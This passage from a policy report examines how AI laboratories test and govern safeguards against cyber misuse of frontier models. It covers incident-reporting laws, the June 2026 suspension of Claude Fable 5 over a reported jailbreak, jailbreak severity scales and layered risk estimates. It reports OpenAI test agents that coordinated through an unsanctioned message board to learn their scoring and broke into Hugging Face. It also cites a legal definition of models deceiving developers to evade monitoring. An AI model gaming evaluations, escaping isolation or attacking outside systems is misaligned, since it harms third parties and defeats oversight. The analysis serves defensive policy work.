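The customer also has to appeal before the evidence is deleted. A company that receives a suspension notice on day 28 of the 30-day storage period could lose its best evidence over a weekend, so a notice should pause deletion of the relevant records.

A law firm or a hospital may be unable to share the records at all. It could still provide evidence from outside the conversation, such as a signed contract or a letter from the owner of the tested system. The laboratory could also run a second detector on the customer's copy and receive only the new result. This would correct some mistakes without exposing the content. If both detectors were trained on similar examples, though, it would correct fewer than a human reviewer would. The remaining disputes would have to go to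 an independent reviewer.

A laboratory that has not read the evidence should also be slower to suspend access. It can limit an account immediately on the basis of a severity score, because a limit is easy to undo. But unless the suspected harm is extreme, it should give a hospital a chance to respond before cutting off the whole organisation.

### Legal duties to report incidents

Companies mostly set their own policies on when to call the police about a user. Separate laws require AI developers to report certain serious incidents involving their models to governments. California's and the European Union's laws are in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

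| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report an appropriate authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
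| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay, with limits of 2 to 15 days in the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Applies since 2 August 2025, enforceable by the European Commission since 2 August 2026 |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

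- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

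A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in a specified way, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The EU's definition is broader. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act itself gives no number of days. The code of practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets limits for the first report that depend on the harm:

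- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for the other kinds of serious harm.

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

These laws fit the two cases poorly. SB 53 was not yet in force during the 2025 espionage campaign and probably would not have covered it, because Anthropic reported neither mass casualties nor damage on that scale. The EU code's five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches is the closest match, but it would have expired halfway through Anthropic's ten-day investigation. A company in the same position may therefore have to send a first report before it knows how many victims there are.

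None of the three laws would have made OpenAI call the RCMP in June 2025. They cover incidents that have already happened or failures of the model, and at that point OpenAI had only seen a user write about violence. Even the later shooting was below California's threshold of more than 50 victims. A government that wants companies to report dangerous users needs a separate rule with its own threshold, and Canada is trying to write one.

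Deadlines that start when a company discovers an incident also create a problem when customers review their own alerts. If a bank's analysts learn from their records that an agent has damaged another company's systems, the laboratory may know only that the bank received a severe alert about hacking. California's 15-day period might not begin until the bank tells the laboratory what happened. A laboratory that lets customers investigate their own alerts should therefore require them by contract to report serious incidents within a day or two.

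## Testing after release

An incident usually means that somebody has found a weakness the laboratory's pre-launch tests missed. Continued testing after release gives the laboratory a chance to find the next one first. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was, and the model went offline for almost three weeks.

### Fable 5's evidence at launch

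In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for weaknesses they report. Anthropic said at launch that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak. An outside partner sent Fable single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, both with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none.

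The UK AI Security Institute got further. Anthropic's announcement says only that the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives more detail, citing Fable's system card. The institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to the longer tasks that agents perform.

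On 12 June Anthropic still said that no tester had found a jailbreak that unblocked a wide range of hacking abilities. But the institute's result is probably a better guide than the bounty to what a well-funded attacker could do, because a few specialists made quick progress and had little time to continue.

### Why launch results go out of date

Far more people attack a model after its release than before. Suppose each hour of effort has the same small probability *r* of producing a universal jailbreak. The probability of finding none in *n* hours is then

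(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If *r* is the chance of finding a universal jailbreak in any given hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours stays above 5% as long as *r* is below about 0.3%. The bounty result is compatible with one universal jailbreak for about every 330 hours of effort. At that rate, people who spent 10,000 hours trying to jailbreak Fable in its first week would find about 30. The true rate may be much lower, but 1,000 hours without a success cannot show that it is.

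Attackers also learn new techniques. CNAS reports that in January 2026, 1,700 hours of red-teaming, with 198,000 attempts, produced no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's defences. In February the UK institute developed a stronger attack method, and in April it needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two companies' defences differ, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, a laboratory relying on a January test would not have known how well its safeguards resisted the February method.

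Testing after release may never end. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof does not establish how long an attacker needs to find a prompt that works, which a laboratory can measure and try to increase.

The tools around a model change too. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and organises its steps. A model that seemed too weak to need strong safeguards at launch may therefore need them a few months later, even if the model itself has not changed.

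Laboratories also change their safeguards. For example, when Anthropic let Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities, earlier tests of what Fable would refuse no longer matched the product's behavior.

### The Amazon report

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day and added that other laboratories' models worried him too.

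Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The NSA replied that it believed someone could remove Fable's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

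A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or make it available to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to a technology as an export.

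Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Both were offline by about 10 p.m. Customers kept access to Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8.

### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

Officials said they had acted because Anthropic would not. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico that "export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals). Another official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials also told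 Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos, which, if correct, gave the government good reason to hurry.

The government probably had reasons for the order besides the jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports a wider national security concern. The government had also already begun to doubt Anthropic's choice of Mythos users. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

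Anthropic disputed almost all of this. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known. Sources close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything, and told reporters that the government had known of the launch in advance and not objected. Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It warned that recalling models over findings like this one would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

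Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government had greatly overreacted to it, since the model had done work that defenders need from any AI model.

Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. Anthropic reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

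This comparison is good evidence that the examples in the report gave attackers nothing new. It does not resolve the NSA's broader concern that someone could remove the guardrails and reach abilities that only Mythos has. The NSA's evidence is not public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

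Given an NSA warning three days after launch, the government could reasonably ask for a quick precaution, but 90 minutes is too short to reproduce a jailbreak, try variations and compare the results with other models. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress there had been no review across agencies and that the law did not require one. The government could have asked Anthropic to send every cybersecurity question to Opus 4.8 while both sides tested the claim, which would have let an accountant in Toronto, for example, keep using Fable for spreadsheets.

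Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, though the order might not have survived a court challenge. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the policy group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground", since Congress had not designed these powers for models that people use over the internet.

### The return on 1 July

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of users. The group consisted of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

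Fable became available again with a stricter classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but caused more false alarms. Anthropic said the answers in the remaining cases lacked the detail an attacker would need.

Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to tell it about malicious activity, according to a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Anthropic said separately that it would give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier, and to those models' safeguards. Neither side published a threshold for future suspensions, so another laboratory could not tell from this episode which jailbreak would get its model suspended.

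### A severity score for jailbreaks

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale that could help to set such a threshold. Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, meaning how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
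- breadth, meaning how many kinds of target or attack it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, meaning how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
- discoverability, meaning how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. An assessor may raise the calculated level, for instance when a fix will take a long time, but may not lower it.

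Suppose someone posts a jailbreak for Fable on a public forum. The post shows Fable finding the missing length check in the payments firm's login program. A week later, another tester finds that the same wording gets Fable to write exploits for many other programs, using flaws that no other public model can find.

| Axis (invented finding) | As first reported | After more testing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models find the same flaw | 4, because the exploits are at expert level and unavailable elsewhere |
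| Breadth | 0, because it works on one flaw | Highest score |
| Ease of weaponisation | Highest score, because it works first time | Highest score |
| Discoverability | Highest score, because it is public | Highest score |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

Both columns use the same jailbreak wording and differ only in the amount of testing. Anthropic and the government had a similar disagreement in June, when Anthropic assessed what the Amazon report demonstrated, while officials feared what else the technique might make possible. An assessor should therefore publish the score with a list of what the testers tried, and treat a low score as provisional until someone has seriously tried to extend the finding.

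*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how a jailbreak's score can also change over time. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe. Today the same output would score zero because any scanner can detect it.

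Measuring a jailbreak against the tools attackers already have makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it can hide a general rise in danger. If every laboratory's models become better at hacking, each new jailbreak adds less to what attackers can already do and scores lower, even though attackers are more capable than before. A government that wants to track the overall danger would need a separate measure with a fixed baseline.

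CNAS proposes a scale with an axis for depth, which separates a jailbreak that works in one exchange from one that works throughout an agent's long task. Anthropic's draft has no such axis, although a jailbroken agent can do much more than a jailbroken chatbot.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses a score from 0 to 10 that rewards a technique for working on many companies' models:

score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.3 × *S* + 0.3 × *D*)

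*V* is the share of companies affected, *M* the share of models, *S* the share of subjects on which the technique works, and *D* the danger of the output, each from 0 to 1. If a tester tries a jailbreak on 31 models from five companies and it works on only one, its 0DIN score is at most about 6.5, however dangerous that model is. The same jailbreak could still be critical on Anthropic's scale. A company that buys models from several suppliers would get more use from 0DIN's score, but Anthropic's scale is better for deciding whether to withdraw a model.

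Resilient Cyber warns against relying too heavily on any single number. Security teams have long rated ordinary software flaws with a similar system called CVSS, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using it to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. A CVSS score does not show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. Likewise, the same jailbreak is far less serious in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that controls a company's live systems. Resilient Cyber also thinks an independent standards body should own the scale, because companies that rate jailbreaks of their own models have a reason to rate them low.

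Anthropic called its scale an early draft and invited criticism. It does not appear to have published a later version by early December 2026.

### A retesting cycle

A severity score helps a laboratory decide what to do about a jailbreak it knows of. To find the others, it needs rules for when to test again. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body, describes capability thresholds that trigger more scrutiny or stronger safeguards. A sample safety framework by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes independent assessments after release as well as before. A laboratory could turn these general commitments into a schedule such as this one:

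| Trigger | Tests | Decision | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody reports a jailbreak | Reproduce it, try variations, run the same tasks on weaker models | Fix it, restrict the model or suspend it, according to severity | Send all requests in that field to an older model |
| The laboratory changes a classifier | Replay old jailbreaks and a fixed set of harmless requests | Release it if it prevents more harm than its extra false alarms cost | Restore the previous classifier |
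| A new tool or harness appears | Run whole hacking tasks with it | Keep the current safeguards or strengthen them | Remove the tool, if the laboratory supplies it |
| The laboratory releases a new model | Repeat the full launch tests | Choose the access tiers | Return users to the previous model |
| A tier admits more people | Attack from an account in that tier | Admit everyone, or only some | Put new members back on standard safeguards |
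| Three months pass without a test | Hire a team that has not attacked the model before | As for a reported jailbreak | As for a reported jailbreak |

After someone reports a jailbreak, testers should focus on variations of it. A classifier that stops 99% of attempts with one wording may stop far fewer once an attacker rephrases the prompt. Even with the original wording, an attacker who keeps trying may eventually succeed. Testers should record how many tries an attack needs and how useful the answer is to the attacker, as well as the share of attempts that fail.

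A laboratory can test a new classifier on live traffic without affecting users by letting it label requests while the old one still decides what to block. Suppose the new classifier would flag 1.5% of a million harmless requests, and the old one flags 1%. Switching would send another 5,000 harmless requests to a weaker model, which would cost $25,000 at the hypothetical $5 each used earlier. If sending an intruder to the weaker model prevents $10,000 of harm, the new classifier is worth using if it catches at least three more intruders than the old one in the same traffic.

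The laboratory should set these limits in writing before it sees the results. After a public scandal, staff will be tempted to accept too many false alarms, and just before an important launch they may be tempted to accept serious gaps in the safeguards. Written limits also give the people who run the tests a standard to cite when a manager wants to release despite the results.

Rolling back a release takes more than restoring the old version. Restoring an old classifier brings back the gap that the new one closed, so the laboratory may need to limit the affected feature at the same time. An agent that is halfway through a job when its model changes should save its work and stop cleanly. Customers who reach the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft depend on those companies to make the same change. When Fable returned on 1 July, Anthropic restored its own services first and said the cloud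 platforms would follow as quickly as possible.

A laboratory should rehearse all this, including withdrawing a model from one group of users. In June, Anthropic could switch Fable off for everyone within hours but could not switch it off only for the people named in the order.

### Outside testers

A laboratory's own staff know its safeguards best, but they share its assumptions and its interest in launching the model. Outside testers vary in what they can see, who pays or appoints them, and what they may publish.

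| Tester | Access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty hunters | The released model, and sometimes classifiers that are not yet public | The laboratory sets the rules and pays for findings | Depends on the bounty's terms |
| Government institutes | Models and safeguards, often before release, by agreement | No commercial tie to the laboratory, but they answer to governments | Depends on the agreement and on government secrecy |
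| METR staff at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | An outside nonprofit that needs Anthropic's permission to be there | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | A scope agreed with each | Outside organisations chosen by OpenAI | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Not yet clear | The company hires them | Not yet clear |

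**Bounty hunters** work most like real attackers. Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic looks for universal jailbreaks in released models and tests whether its monitoring detects the attempts. After the June episode, Anthropic opened a separate channel for jailbreaks of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards and began setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. Bounties are good at producing successful attacks, but failed attempts are hard to interpret because someone who gives up after 40 hours may report nothing. The laboratory therefore needs to record the hours spent and the methods tried.

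**Government institutes** have specialist staff and may know about threats that they cannot discuss in public. OpenAI gave CAISI and the UK institute access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its abilities and safeguards, according to its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). But CAISI belongs to the department that suspended Fable, so a laboratory that shows it a weakness may give the department grounds for another suspension. A law that gave companies a fixed time to repair the weaknesses they disclose would make it easier for them to be frank.

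**Embedded assessors** are outside evaluators who have access inside a laboratory over a period of time, so they can examine much more than the model's answers. They might learn that staff raised a concern before launch and see how managers handled it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have this kind of access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because METR's access depends on Anthropic's permission, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiner. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

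OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Having four groups makes OpenAI less exposed to one group's blind spots, but if each sees only its own part, they may all miss a problem that spans several parts. METR's presence at both companies lets it compare their practices, but a method it overlooks could go unnoticed at both.

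Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under a voluntary accord signed with President Trump in September, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know exactly what to check. Auditors usually examine whether a company follows its own procedures. They could find, for example, that a company skipped a retest it had promised, but someone else would still have to test the model by attacking it.

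### When a test harms someone else

Tests can themselves cause damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contract researcher worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR says that, apart from the removals marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

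The investigation also changed the explanation of the agents' behavior. OpenAI's early account, as reported by The Decoder, was that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI would score them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and kept coordinating after they had found the answers. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the agents' main aim.

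To measure what a model can do at its worst, testers often switch off the safeguards that protect everyone else. They may also give it better tools and more time than a customer would. A test therefore needs an access tier of its own, with at least these limits:

- the agents can reach only machines set up for the test, and cannot reach one another unless the test requires it;
- any passwords they receive work nowhere else and expire when the test ends;
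- a separate system watches their network traffic and can stop every agent at once;
- a named person is on duty for as long as the test runs.

These limits make a test less realistic, because testers cannot see what an agent in a sealed network would do on the open internet. They can recover some realism by building imitation websites and company networks inside the sandbox. For the most capable models, keeping other people's systems out of the test justifies making it slightly less informative.

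The METR and Redwood Research investigators do not expect better security alone to prevent a repeat as agents become more capable. METR wants companies to keep a log of such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, including how training produced the agents' motives. Laboratories should also monitor their own tests at least as closely as they monitor customers. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, so a system that monitored only customer accounts would have missed them.

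## How a choice in one layer changes the others

A laboratory that tests each safeguard separately can still misjudge the whole service, because one decision often affects several safeguards. For example, approving a hospital's security team changes what its staff may ask, what the classifier lets through and what a reviewer considers normal. A rough estimate of the total harm helps the laboratory compare such decisions.

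### Estimating the combined risk

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the harm from one kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. For a hosted model, this becomes

expected harm = *N* × *M* × *h*

*N* is the number of misuse attempts per year, *M* is the chance that every layer misses an attempt, and *h* is the average harm the model adds per missed attempt. Anterola and colleagues multiply the result by a factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access and possibly above 1 for open weights.

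Nobody knows these numbers well. Anterola and colleagues offer theirs only as illustrations, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) advises against basing decisions on the exact figures from its nine risk models. The formula works better for comparing two designs for the same service, since a wrong guess about *N* or *h* often affects both designs.

Suppose a service faces 10,000 attempts a year, 100 of them through accounts stolen from vetted users. The figures in this table are invented, and the layers fail independently within each column.

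| | Ordinary accounts | Stolen vetted accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 9,900 | 100 |
| Account check misses | 20% | 100% |
| Real-time classifier misses | 10% | 80% |
| Later monitoring misses | 5% | 50% |
| All three miss | 0.1% | 40% |
| Successful attempts | about 10 | 40 |
| Harm at $500,000 each | about $5 million | $20 million |

As in the earlier example of a defender's stolen account, one theft weakens all three layers. Here, 1% of the attempts cause 80% of the harm.

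If the laboratory tested each layer on the full mix of attempts, it would measure miss rates of 20.8%, 10.7% and about 5.5%. Multiplying these rates predicts about 12 successes a year, but the true number is 50. To avoid this error, the laboratory should calculate the harm separately for each route an attacker might take, then add the results.

This also changes which improvement is worth paying for. Halving the classifier's misses on ordinary accounts would prevent about five successful attacks, while halving the number of attempts through stolen accounts would prevent about 20. A laboratory that looked only at the classifier's overall score might pay for the less effective improvement.

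Layers can also fail together without any theft. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. Combining one of these judges with a set of fixed rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

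*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that AI judges miss the same actions because models trained in similar ways share blind spots. Yang could not tell whether this was the cause or whether some actions are hard for any judge to recognise. Either way, a second AI classifier may add much less than its own accuracy suggests. Improving one layer can also leave the combined system no better. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer missed fewer actions on its own but caught no more of the actions that three AI judges together had missed.

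Fixed rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions in a collection from fields they did not cover. Yang also did not test attackers who adapted to the safeguards, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that avoids them all.

### What each exchange costs, and who pays

Stronger identity checks allow looser classifiers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic offer security professionals this exchange. In the example, the classifier misses 80% of attacks from vetted accounts instead of 10%. If nothing else changed, vetting would have to cut attempts from those accounts to an eighth to keep harm at the same level. In the table, monitoring also becomes less effective, so vetting would have to cut attempts further. Applicants give up time and some privacy, and honest people who cannot qualify keep the strict classifier. If the laboratory loosens the classifier more than the vetting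 justifies, the extra attacks harm people who never agreed to the exchange.

Storing less data calls for stricter real-time blocking. Suppose that without stored conversations, later monitoring of ordinary accounts misses 50% of attacks instead of 5%. To compensate, the real-time classifier would have to miss 1% instead of 10%, and it would probably block many more honest requests. The laboratory could apply the stricter setting only to customers who refuse storage, so that the customers who gain privacy are the ones who accept the extra blocking. If it applied that setting to everyone, a student whose conversations it stores would have honest requests blocked for the sake of a bank's privacy. Even a very strict classifier only partly replaces records when an attacker works across many sessions.

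Wider access slows human review unless the laboratory hires more reviewers. Suppose 1,000 approved users produce 200 cases a month, and the review team can handle 400. The team can keep up with 2,000 users, but with 4,000 the backlog grows by 400 cases a month, and after three months a new case waits three months for a decision. In the espionage campaign of 2025, Claude could scan a target and develop an exploit in one to four hours, so a review that late would not prevent the damage.

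Yang's results show how much the speed of review matters. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human instead of blocking or allowing them. Counting referrals as misses instead of catches reversed five of the study's conclusions. A laboratory should therefore count a referral as a catch only if somebody will act on it in time. Slow reviews prolong attacks on victims and leave honest users suspended for longer, while the laboratory collects revenue from new customers. It could avoid these delays by admitting new users only as fast as its reviewers can handle their cases.

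A faster release needs a larger safety margin, because the laboratory has had less time to make its classifiers precise. Anthropic accepted a larger margin for biology when it launched Fable 5, which left biologists with Opus. But once most customers are happy, the laboratory has less commercial reason to fix a classifier that causes problems for a small group. A published date for reviewing the margin would give biologists a commitment they could hold the laboratory to.

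Outsiders also bear the risk that someone will find a jailbreak that gets past even a wide margin. A laboratory can estimate this risk before launch. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates the publication of a jailbreak by assuming that the model then behaves as if it had no safeguards. It also assumes publication does not change how often people attempt misuse, which seems optimistic because an easy method would probably attract people who had not tried before. A laboratory using this approach should repeat the simulation with many more attempts, and delay the release if it could not fix the jailbreak before the harm became unacceptable.

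### One agent, two releases

Imagine an agent that can search software for flaws, write exploits and run commands on a network. A laboratory wants to release it both to the public and to hospital security teams. These settings would be a reasonable start:

| Layer | Public | Hospital security teams | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Finds and fixes flaws in source code, but does not write exploits | Also examines compiled programs and writes exploits | Hospitals must check devices whose source code they do not have |
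| Identity | Email address and payment card | The laboratory verifies the hospital, which names up to 20 staff, each with a hardware key | Looser safeguards make an account more valuable to a thief |
| The agent's authority | A sandbox with no internet connection | A token lasting 15 minutes, and a gateway that admits only listed hospital addresses | Hospital staff need to test real systems, but only their own |
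| Real-time check | A wide margin, with a weaker model for flagged requests | A narrow margin, with a block on theft of patient data and on attacks outside the list | A request for an exploit is normal work for a hospital tester |
| Records | The laboratory keeps conversations for 30 days | The hospital keeps them, and the laboratory receives the type and severity of each alert | The hospital's conversations may contain patient data |
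| Response | Automatic limits, then human review of repeated flags | An analyst on call answers severe alerts within an hour, and the laboratory can stop one session | Cutting off the whole hospital during an attack could endanger patients |
| Testing after release | A jailbreak bounty, and old jailbreaks replayed after every change | The same tests, plus a quarterly exercise with a "stolen" staff account | Theft is the easiest way to get the hospital version |

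The hospital settings depend heavily on the gateway. Suppose thieves use hospital accounts for 20 attacks a year on outsiders, and 40% get past the other layers, as in the earlier table. Eight would succeed, causing $4 million of harm at $500,000 each. If the gateway stopped nine out of ten of these, the expected harm would fall to $400,000. The gateway can do this because it compares network addresses rather than judging whether a conversation sounds legitimate, so a stolen login or a clever prompt is not enough to get past it.

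A thief could still use the agent to attack the hospital. The agent should therefore need a second employee's approval before it tests or changes a live medical device, since even a well-meant test might crash an old infusion pump. Two people should also have to approve any new address on the gateway's list, and the laboratory should receive notice of it. Otherwise, a thief with an administrator's login could add a target.

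These conditions put much of the cost on the hospital, which has to pay for the gateway and the on-call analyst. A small hospital may not be able to afford either. Giving it the full agent without those protections would make its account the easiest to steal. It would do better with a product that scans its systems and returns only a list of repairs. On the public side, the main loser is the freelance tester who has permission to write exploits but no organisation to vouch for them.

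### When open models catch up

None of these settings applies once an attacker can download a comparable model. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 165 for April's Claude Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models in October. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

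The gap in general ability looks shorter. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open model arrives, so any single figure depends partly on the measurement date. Raschka also counted only public models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A LessWrong analysis, *how far behind are open models*, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would bring it close to Epoch's figure for hacking.

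In July, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the institute's own tests to put the hacking gap between open-weight and frontier models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three simulated networks, although neither finished the hardest one. Anyone could therefore download a model with roughly these abilities less than five months after Anthropic had reserved Mythos 5 for approved users.

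Open models can also be cheaper to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for two older Claude models that performed similarly. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They published the work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards did little to impede its tests of earlier open models.

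Once such a model is available, an intruder can look for the flaw in the payments firm's login program without stealing a vetted account. In the formula, restricting the hosted model can then prevent only the harm it would add beyond what the open model makes possible. The laboratory should therefore review its tiers whenever a strong open model appears. It could give ordinary users the security help that attackers can already get, and keep restricting abilities that only its newest model has.

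### Whether the delay helps defenders

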